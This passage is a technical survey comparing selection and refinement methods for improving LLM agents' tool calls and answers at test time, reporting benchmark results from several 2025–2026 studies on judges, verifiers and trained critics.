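If the agent executes candidates before selection, they can also interfere with one another. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, describe parallel runs that share one live workspace. If one run deletes a record, it is gone for the others too. A judge must therefore compare candidates before the agent executes them. These can be single actions, as in the web tests of Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, or plans for a whole task.

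### How SELF-POT adapted the two methods

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, published in October 2026, tested both methods on a benchmark called SELF-POT. Its 350 tasks are 60 maths problems, 100 programming problems, 160 workflows in AppWorld's simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The researchers compared five low-cost models with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, which made a single attempt at each task. They finalized the tasks before testing and counted every model call, including planning and judging, toward a token limit and a dollar cost.

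On the workflow and command-line tasks, the agent could not reset the environment or choose among finished runs. For selection, the model wrote two or four plans based on the task and the starting state, without calling any tools, and picked one. The agent then carried out only that plan. If the model did not name a plan in the required format, the attempt ended.

For refinement, the agent started work at once, and the same model reviewed its progress after every two turns. The model considered the goal, the visible state and recent errors, then advised the agent to continue, repair something, make a new plan or stop. The program added this advice to the history. The model therefore repaired a run in progress rather than revising calls before they ran.

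Compared with a single attempt, the token limit was twice as high for two plans and four times as high for four plans or periodic review. Actual use was often far below the limit.

### Workflow and command-line results

The table shows how many of the 160 workflows each model completed.

| Model | Single attempt | Two plans | Four plans | Periodic review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78 | 82 | 81 | 55 |
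| GLM-5 | 22 | 11 | 10 | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 19 | 1 | 0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 148 | – | – | – |

With periodic review, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 23 fewer tasks than with a single attempt, a significant drop even after correction for the study's 44 comparisons. It completed 11 tasks that it had failed without review and failed 34 that it had completed. Some of these changes are due to chance, because each method used a new run. Review also raised the cost per task from $0.020 to $0.030. Choosing between two plans cost about the same as a single attempt, but its gain of four tasks was not significant.

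The researchers could not examine why review did harm, because AppWorld's terms of use kept them from inspecting individual test runs. Reviewing every two turns may have been too often. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a study of coding agents, the agent solved 76.6% of tasks when a verifier stepped in only as the agent was finishing, which covered 4% of steps. It solved 75.0% when the verifier stepped in every five steps, which covered 21%. The difference is small, but the extra checks had no visible benefit. Agents may also do much of this checking already. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that ten models almost always checked their finished work on command-line tasks without being instructed to.

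Flash's results give a rough correction rate of 13% (11 of 82 failures) and a damage rate of 44% (34 of 78 successes). At those rates, review would help only an agent that completed fewer than about 24% of tasks on its own. In a 50-task pilot in a household simulation, Vasudev and colleagues found that interrupting Qwen-3-8B rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, which puts the break-even success rate at 18%. The damage rate is imprecise because few runs succeeded, but the agent's success rate was well below 18%, and on the full set of 202 tasks a warning raised it from 5.8% to 8.6%.

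That gain fits the idea that refinement suits agents that usually fail, but a low success rate is not enough for refinement to help. Qwen3-Next completed no workflows with or without review. Review could not have lowered its success rate, but the model could not use the advice either.

On the 30 command-line tasks, Flash solved three with a single attempt, three with either number of plans and none with periodic review. The three it solved when choosing between two plans were different from those it solved with a single attempt. GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next solved none with any method they ran. Opus solved 13. The researchers did not try the checking methods on GPT-OSS and MiniMax, which had both scored zero. Scores this low are weak evidence about either method.

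SELF-POT provides only limited evidence about model strength. Each model ran each task once per method. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next used refinement, because the other models' context windows were too small to hold both a full draft and a full criticism. Opus used neither method, so the study cannot show which would suit a strong model. Opus has little to gain from review on these workflows, since it failed only 12.

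### Plans that never reached the tools

GPT-OSS and MiniMax did worse with plan selection mainly because they failed to complete the planning step. With two plans, GPT-OSS failed at this step on 117 of 160 tasks and MiniMax on 159. Some replies contained no final plan, and others contained tool calls where the program expected a plan or a choice. In both cases, the program stopped before the agent had done anything.

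GPT-OSS completed three of the other 43 tasks (7%), compared with 9% of all tasks in a single attempt. These results show that the two models struggled with the procedure, but they do not show whether comparing plans would have helped them. GLM-5 also did worse, but the researchers do not attribute its losses to the same fault.

Because the agent had not yet acted, the program could have fallen back on letting it start work without a plan. This might have prevented most of the loss, but the researchers did not test it. If GPT-OSS had completed 9% of the 117 blocked tasks, its total would have risen from 3 to about 14, close to the 15 it completed in a single attempt.

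Small models often have trouble with the format of tool calls. Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, tested 39 open-weight models and one hosted model on a database agent. In 76% of the 2,100 failed runs they analysed, the model had already used at least one tool. Of the 69 final messages they read, 27 contained a complete tool call written as ordinary text, which the program did not run. After five changes to the server and none to the models, six models improved by 6 to 21 successes out of 30.

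*When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) found a different balance in a sample of smaller models' failures. About 68% involved no tool call, and 32% involved a malformed one, such as a call to `database_query` when the tool was named `db_query_tool`. The SELF-POT software also accepted some misplaced calls, recovering those that models had written as text. These made up 24% of Qwen3-Next's calls on workflows.

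Each checking step adds replies that must be in the right format. Suppose a model gets the format right 95% of the time. If writing two plans and choosing one takes three replies, all three will be usable only about 86% of the time. A single attempt avoids this added risk, so a model that often breaks the format can lose more from the extra steps than it gains from a better plan.

### Keeping an answer when the judge fails

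The same weakness appears in programming problems, where the system can keep every draft. Each of the five models attempted 100 problems once, and 419 of the 500 attempts succeeded. Each model then wrote three programs per problem and picked one. At least one program was right in 457 of the 500 cases, but the system submitted a right one in only 376.

In 64 of the 81 missed opportunities, the system returned no valid choice, and in the other 17 the judge picked a wrong or empty program. For 359 problems, every recorded program was right, but the system still failed on 44 of them because it returned no usable choice.

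The researchers then applied other rules to the same saved programs. Under the fallback rule, the system submitted the first non-empty program whenever the judge gave no usable answer. Under selection by public examples, it ran all three programs on the sample inputs in the problem statement and kept the one with the most correct outputs.

| Problems solved out of 100 | Single attempt | Model judge | Judge with fallback | Public examples |
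|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| Total out of 500 | 419 | 376 | 437 | 453 |

The fallback recovered 61 problems at no extra cost, so the judge went from doing worse than single attempts to doing better. Choosing programs by public examples did better still, and it cost 12 to 49% less because it needed no judge. Among the 98 problems with both right and wrong programs to choose from, public examples led to a right program for 94, the judge with fallback for 78 and the judge alone for 61.

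Weaker models did not consistently fail more often at judging. GPT-OSS had the second-highest single-attempt score but lost 25 problems because judging produced no valid choice, while Qwen3-Next, with the second-lowest score, lost only one for that reason. GPT-OSS also had the smallest context window of the five models, which left less room for judging. On workflows, failures of the checking step hurt weaker models most, but these judging failures seem to be partly due to the software and its limits.

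Maths problems have no public examples. From 292 sets of three answers, the judge chose a right answer 185 times (186 with the fallback) and majority voting did so 182 times. This difference could be due to chance, and voting cost 12 to 21% less. The judges nearly always named a valid choice, but sometimes chose a wrong answer when a right one was available, as Qwen3-Next did for eight of 38 such problems.

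Refinement changed very little on the maths and programming problems. Across 320 attempts, with Flash and Qwen3-Next each working on 160 problems, revision corrected one wrong answer, made one right answer wrong, and replaced one answer that the token limit had cut off. In another case, Flash used up its tokens while criticising a correct program, and the system submitted nothing when it could have returned the original program and kept the success.

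A live agent can use this kind of fallback only before it acts. For a payment, running an unchecked draft may be worse than stopping, so the program could ask the user instead. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval before any call it does not classify as harmless or exactly restorable.

### Reviewing each call before it runs

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) compared refinement and selection on single tool calls before the agent executed them. GPT-4o acted as the agent in simulated customer service, and a second copy of GPT-4o reviewed its proposals. In refinement, the reviewer could send a response back up to five times. In selection, the agent wrote five candidates, and the reviewer either picked one directly or scored each one. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

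| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Refinement | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Selection, direct choice | 42.7 | 61.1 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Selection, scoring | 47.3 | 60.5 | 45.3 | 51.0 |

Refinement had the highest average, but all of its gain came from telecom tasks, and selection by scoring did better on airline tasks. With a reviewer prompt written for this benchmark, selection by scoring averaged 53.8% and refinement 52.9%. The better method therefore depended on the prompt and the type of task, even though the agent and reviewer used the same model throughout.

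The reviewer also made a mistake specific to checking before execution. On a simpler test of single tool calls, it rejected valid calls as incomplete because they had no results, even though the calls had not run yet. This caused needless rounds of review in 23% of cases. Telling the reviewer that a tool call alone is a complete response cut this to 8%.

### Choosing among simulated runs

A plan leaves out how the tools will respond, which may limit what a judge can learn from it. Li, Inan and colleagues tried to supply those responses without changing the real environment. When the agent proposes an action, a simulator predicts the tool's reply. The simulator can make up to six read-only queries to look up real records and use short Python programs to work out the result. The agent continues until it has a complete simulated run. The same model judges several such runs and chooses one, and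 the researchers measured whether the chosen run succeeded in the real environment.

The table shows success rates on AppWorld, averaged over its three levels of difficulty.

| Model | One simulated run (%) | Best of four (%) | Best of sixteen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.8 | 66.3 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.3 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 27.6 | 35.8 | 48.7 |

All three models improved, the smallest by 21 points. GPT-5.4 had the highest score with one run but gained the least. Selection can therefore help a fairly weak model even when its actions would have lasting effects, if the simulation is accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 23% with sixteen runs when a simpler simulator predicted each reply in one step without looking anything up.

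This approach needs read-only tools that cover the relevant records, and someone could change those records between the simulation and the real run. Li, Inan and colleagues did not test refinement, but a model could use the same simulator to check the likely result of a draft call and revise the call before sending it.

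## Models trained to revise or to judge tool calls

Most of the agents in the earlier sections relied on prompts to check their work, but developers can also train a model to check. In the formulas above, training a model to revise should raise the correction rate, r, or lower the damage rate, d, and training it to judge should raise choice accuracy, q. Either kind of training could change which method suits a model of a given size. Most of the models in these studies have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and models of that size often judge their own answers poorly without such training.

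### Learning when to leave a call alone

In *ToolACE-R*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to revise its own tool calls. Each refinement example contains a request, the tool descriptions, the model's own draft, an instruction to refine it, and the correct call. The model learns to write only the correct call, so it doesn't learn to copy its wrong drafts.

If the draft was already right, the correct call is the same as the draft. In one example, a user asks on 2 October 2024 for a flight from New York to London "tomorrow". The draft has the right cities and the right date, 3 October, so the model learns to return it unchanged.

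The researchers chose examples by difficulty, having the model attempt each one eight times and measuring how much its calls overlapped with the correct one. For a single call to the right tool, the overlap is the number of matching arguments divided by the number of distinct arguments across the two calls. In the earlier hotel example with nights and guests swapped, the city and date match, but the two values for nights and the two for guests count as four distinct arguments, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

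Difficulty is 1 minus the average overlap. Zeng and colleagues dropped examples with a difficulty of 0, which the model always got right, and those at 0.9 or above. An example whose draft is already correct therefore stays in the training set only if the model changed that draft in at least one of its eight attempts. This focuses the training on drafts that revision might spoil.

In use, the trained model stops revising when two versions in a row match, as in ReflecTool, or after five rounds. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks of mostly single requests, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

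| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Trained, single draft | Trained, with refinement | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 76.8 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 84.0 |
| API-Bank | 60.4 | 75.9 | 81.2 | 77.2 |
| ToolAlpaca | 79.0 | 85.5 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| ACEBench | 50.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 87.0 |

Training improved the first draft of a tool call far more than refinement then improved that draft. On BFCL, refinement took an average of 2.4 rounds and added half a point. When Zeng and colleagues had the model revise for up to ten rounds and always used the latest version, accuracy rose and fell between rounds. Stopping once the model repeated an answer gave steadier results, about as good as a majority vote over ten successive versions.

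The gain on API-Bank is more notable because LeVine and colleagues found that refinement with prompted checklists lowered four OpenAI models' scores on that benchmark. Training may have reduced the damage rate, but the two studies also used different models and prompts. Zeng and colleagues did not test refinement with the untrained Llama model or compare refinement with selection by a judge, so their results do not show that training made refinement the better method.

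They also trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Single-draft accuracy on BFCL rose at every size, and most for the two smallest models. But they report the effect of refinement only for the 8B Llama model, so it is unclear whether size affects how much a trained model gains from revising. On first drafts, the trained 8B model beat the untrained Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 83.3% on BFCL.

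### Practising on failed calls

ToolACE-R revises a call before it runs. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to recover after a tool returns an error or an unhelpful result. They report that earlier tool models failed to correct over 90% of their errors, but that figure comes from two versions of one model, ToolLLM, on a new test of 910 faulty calls.

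| Errors corrected (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 29.7 | 35.4 |
| ToolLLM training | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Cleaned examples only | 49.2 | 50.4 |
| Cleaned examples and practice on errors (Tool-MVR) | 57.6 | 58.9 |

The same two models corrected about a third of their errors before ToolLLM training, so the 90% figure does not describe tool-using models in general. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to training that only imitates successful runs, but the quality of the examples probably mattered more. Their own models corrected about half of the errors after training on cleaned examples, before any practice on mistakes. The researchers judged that 74% of the runs in ToolLLM's training data had faults such as wrong arguments or missing calls.

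For the practice stage, Ma and colleagues had the model retry individual steps from correct runs. When an attempt failed, they kept the wrong call and the tool's reply, and GPT-4 explained the error. For example, a weather service might reject "December 25, 2024" because it needs the date as 2024-12-25. The model then learned to write the explanation and the correct call. This stage used 3,625 examples and raised the correction rate by 8 to 9 points.

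Tool-MVR corrected more errors than GPT-4, which corrected 51.1%. But the test contained only wrong calls, so it could not measure how often the model damages correct calls. On a separate benchmark of 765 complete tasks, training on errors raised the share of tasks completed from 78.8% to 80.5% for Llama and from 76.2% to 83.8% for Qwen, so any damage there was smaller than the benefit.

In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into correct sequences of tool calls by making a call too early, repeating a call, leaving out a necessary call, or corrupting the arguments. In one case, an agent tries to arrange an airport transfer for ten people before it has booked their flight and hotel. A language model helped write the error messages and a short diagnosis of each fault, which people then edited.

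The models learned through reinforcement learning. The reward combined the similarity of the diagnosis to the edited one, whether the tool calls exactly matched the correct ones, and the similarity of the final answer. Missing or extra calls reduced the reward. If it was close to zero, the system used overall text similarity instead, so that nearly correct outputs still received some reward.

The table shows the share of spoiled calls that each model repaired in one attempt and in at least one of five attempts.

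| Model | One attempt, before training (%) | One attempt, after (%) | Five attempts, before (%) | Five attempts, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.6 | 14.9 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.1 | – | 9.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.1 | – | 5.1 | – |

Training helped all three models, but even the best repaired only 15% of the calls in one attempt. With one attempt, the trained Llama model still repaired fewer calls than GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen3 4B repaired more than GPT-4o-mini even before training. The training data also covered the same four kinds of failure that appear in the test.

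Llama's repairs varied much more than Qwen2.5's, so Llama could gain more from a judge that chooses among several repairs. Five attempts with a 4.7% chance of success each would raise the score to at most about 21%, but Llama's score rose faster than that. The single attempt may therefore have used different sampling settings.

On multi-turn BFCL tasks, training raised accuracy by 2.0 points for Llama, 3.9 for Qwen2.5 and 4.5 for Qwen3. The models that started with higher scores gained more, but three models from different releases are too few to show a trend.

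Another option is to train a separate critic. *ToolRM* (2025) trained a 4B model to criticise tool calls, and a second 4B model revised its calls in response. The trained critic raised accuracy on part of ACEBench by 11.4 points, compared with 9.4 points for the untrained critic. Training had a clearer effect on the length of the critic's output, which fell from an average of 3,211 tokens to 1,111.

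### Predicting whether a call will work

In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025) trained a model for selection. Their method, DyMo, teaches a small model from Cohere to write tool calls and to predict the state each call would produce. The training examples for prediction came from logs of earlier calls and their results.

A predicted state could in principle describe everything a call changes, such as how many hotel rooms remain. In these experiments, the results were messages from BFCL's checking software, and the score used only the part that shows whether the call passed. The model therefore acts as a trained judge of calls, whereas Li and colleagues' simulator looked up records and worked out a tool's reply.

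In self-verification sampling, the model writes several calls, predicts the result of each, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of passing. The program runs only that call, so the method suits actions that an agent cannot undo.

After the first stage of training, the model predicted pass or fail correctly for 93.6% of calls, although only about 73% of its own calls passed. The earlier formula for choice accuracy gives a q of about 0.92, compared with 0.55 to 0.90 for the models that Samanta and colleagues tested on their own answers. But the logs came from earlier runs of BFCL, so the model may have seen results for some of the test questions.

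Guo and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 80% of the BFCL questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how success changed with the number of calls sampled.

| Calls sampled | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.4 |

Most of the gain came from the first four calls. The single sampled call is also a weak baseline. When the model always chose the most likely next word, one call scored 86.7%, and choosing among 64 samples improved on that by less than two points. At least one sampled call was right for over 93% of questions, so the judge still missed many correct calls.

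GPT-4o scored 82.1%, below the trained model, but it was tested on the full set of questions and had not been trained on this benchmark. The comparison shows that a small model can catch up with GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but it doesn't establish that the small model is better at judging calls in general.

Selection did more for reliability. The share of tasks that succeeded in all eight trials rose from 75.6% without selection to 86.1% with eight candidates per trial, though selection required eight times as many model calls.

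Guo and colleagues also let the model refuse a request if no candidate had more than a 92% predicted chance of passing. About 94.5% of the calls it made were right, however many candidates it sampled. Sampling more candidates reduced refusals, from 23.8% of requests with one candidate to 13.3% with 64. These figures imply that with 64 candidates, about 82% of requests got a right call and 5% a wrong one, compared with 88% and 12% when the model could not refuse. For payments or bookings, the reduction in wrong calls may be worth the refusals.

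The judge became less balanced during reinforcement learning because most calls now passed, so it had fewer failures to judge. Guo and colleagues report a true-negative rate below 50%, which would normally mean that the judge accepted more than half of the failing calls. But they describe the opposite error, in which it rejected correct calls, so it is unclear which error was more common. They suggest adding more failed calls to training but did not test this.

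### One verifier for both methods

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same trained verifier for refinement and selection, mainly on maths problems. Qwen2.5 7B wrote and revised all the answers. The verifier was Qwen3 4B, which the researchers trained on 15,000 example checks and then with reinforcement learning on another 50,000. It checks each solution once forwards from the problem and once backwards from the answer, and can run short Python programs.

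For selection, the verifier scored up to 128 answers per problem, and the highest-scoring one became the final answer. For refinement, the verifier critiqued a single answer whenever either check found an error, and Qwen2.5 revised it, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Gaokao 2023 uses questions from China's university entrance exam.

| | Untrained 4B: three rounds | Untrained 4B: best of 128 | Trained 4B: three rounds | Trained 4B: best of 128 |
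|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 | 72.4 | 89.8 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 69.6 | 51.9 | 76.4 | 57.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 53.3 |

Training improved both methods but rarely changed which one did better. That depended more on the type of problem than on the verifier's training. Refinement led on MATH-500 and Gaokao before and after training, and selection led on AIME both times. On GSM8K the lead changed, but the methods were within a point of each other.

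Refinement may have done well because the verifier's criticism could supply a step missing from Qwen2.5's answers. The hardest problems may instead have needed many fresh attempts. Qwen2.5 solved fewer than one in five AIME problems on its first try.

The next table shows how often revision with the trained verifier corrected an answer or made it wrong, as percentages of all problems.

| Corrected / made wrong (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
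|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 41.6 / 0.6 | 2.4 / 1.2 | 1.8 / 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 40.3 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 2.3 | 2.6 / 2.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 6.7 | 3.3 / 3.3 |

Nearly all the benefit came in the first round. Zhang and colleagues describe their correction figure as a share of wrong answers, but the arithmetic works only if it is a share of all problems. On MATH-500, 47% of first answers were right, so the trained verifier's first-round correction rate, r, was 78%, and its damage rate, d, was 1.3%. With the untrained verifier, r was 64% and d was 1.7%. Training therefore mainly helped the verifier guide corrections, since the untrained verifier already did little damage. The published accuracy after the first round with the trained verifier, 84.2%, is probably a misprint, because its rates imply 88.0%.

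The trained 4B verifier also beat larger untrained ones in both refinement and selection. On MATH-500, a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 85.8% with refinement and 69.4% with selection, while Mistral Small (24B) reached 67.8% and 51.8%. Part of the advantage may come from longer checks, since the trained verifier used 8,349 tokens per check and the untrained 4B model used 2,560.

The comparison gave the two methods unequal token budgets. At 8,349 tokens per check, scoring 128 answers takes more than a million tokens per problem, while three rounds of refinement take about 25,000 for the checks, plus those for the suggestions and rewrites. Refinement therefore led on MATH-500 and Gaokao with far fewer tokens. On AIME, selection still led with 32 answers, at 46.7%, but used about ten times as many checking tokens as refinement.

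### Training both skills in one model

None of these studies trained one model both to revise and to judge, then compared the two methods at equal compute. ToolACE-R trained revision without a judge, and DyMo trained a model to write and judge calls but not to revise them. In AgentV-RL, the trained verifier did not write the revisions. Zhang cites S²R, a method that trains self-verification and correction together, but its purpose is to improve correction.

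Snell and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, but they tested only one base model, and only on maths problems. Their results therefore do not show how training affects the choice for tool-using models of different sizes.

Training a model in one skill can also change its other skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained only to judge answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Similarly, adding prediction to DyMo's reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a single call from 82.0% to 86.7%. Training a judge could therefore favour selection in two ways, by raising q and by leaving fewer wrong drafts for revision to fix.

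Training a model to revise can also improve its first drafts. In ToolACE-R, adding refinement examples raised single-draft accuracy on BFCL from 84.4% to 85.0%, before the researchers began selecting examples by difficulty. The trained model may therefore have fewer mistakes to correct.
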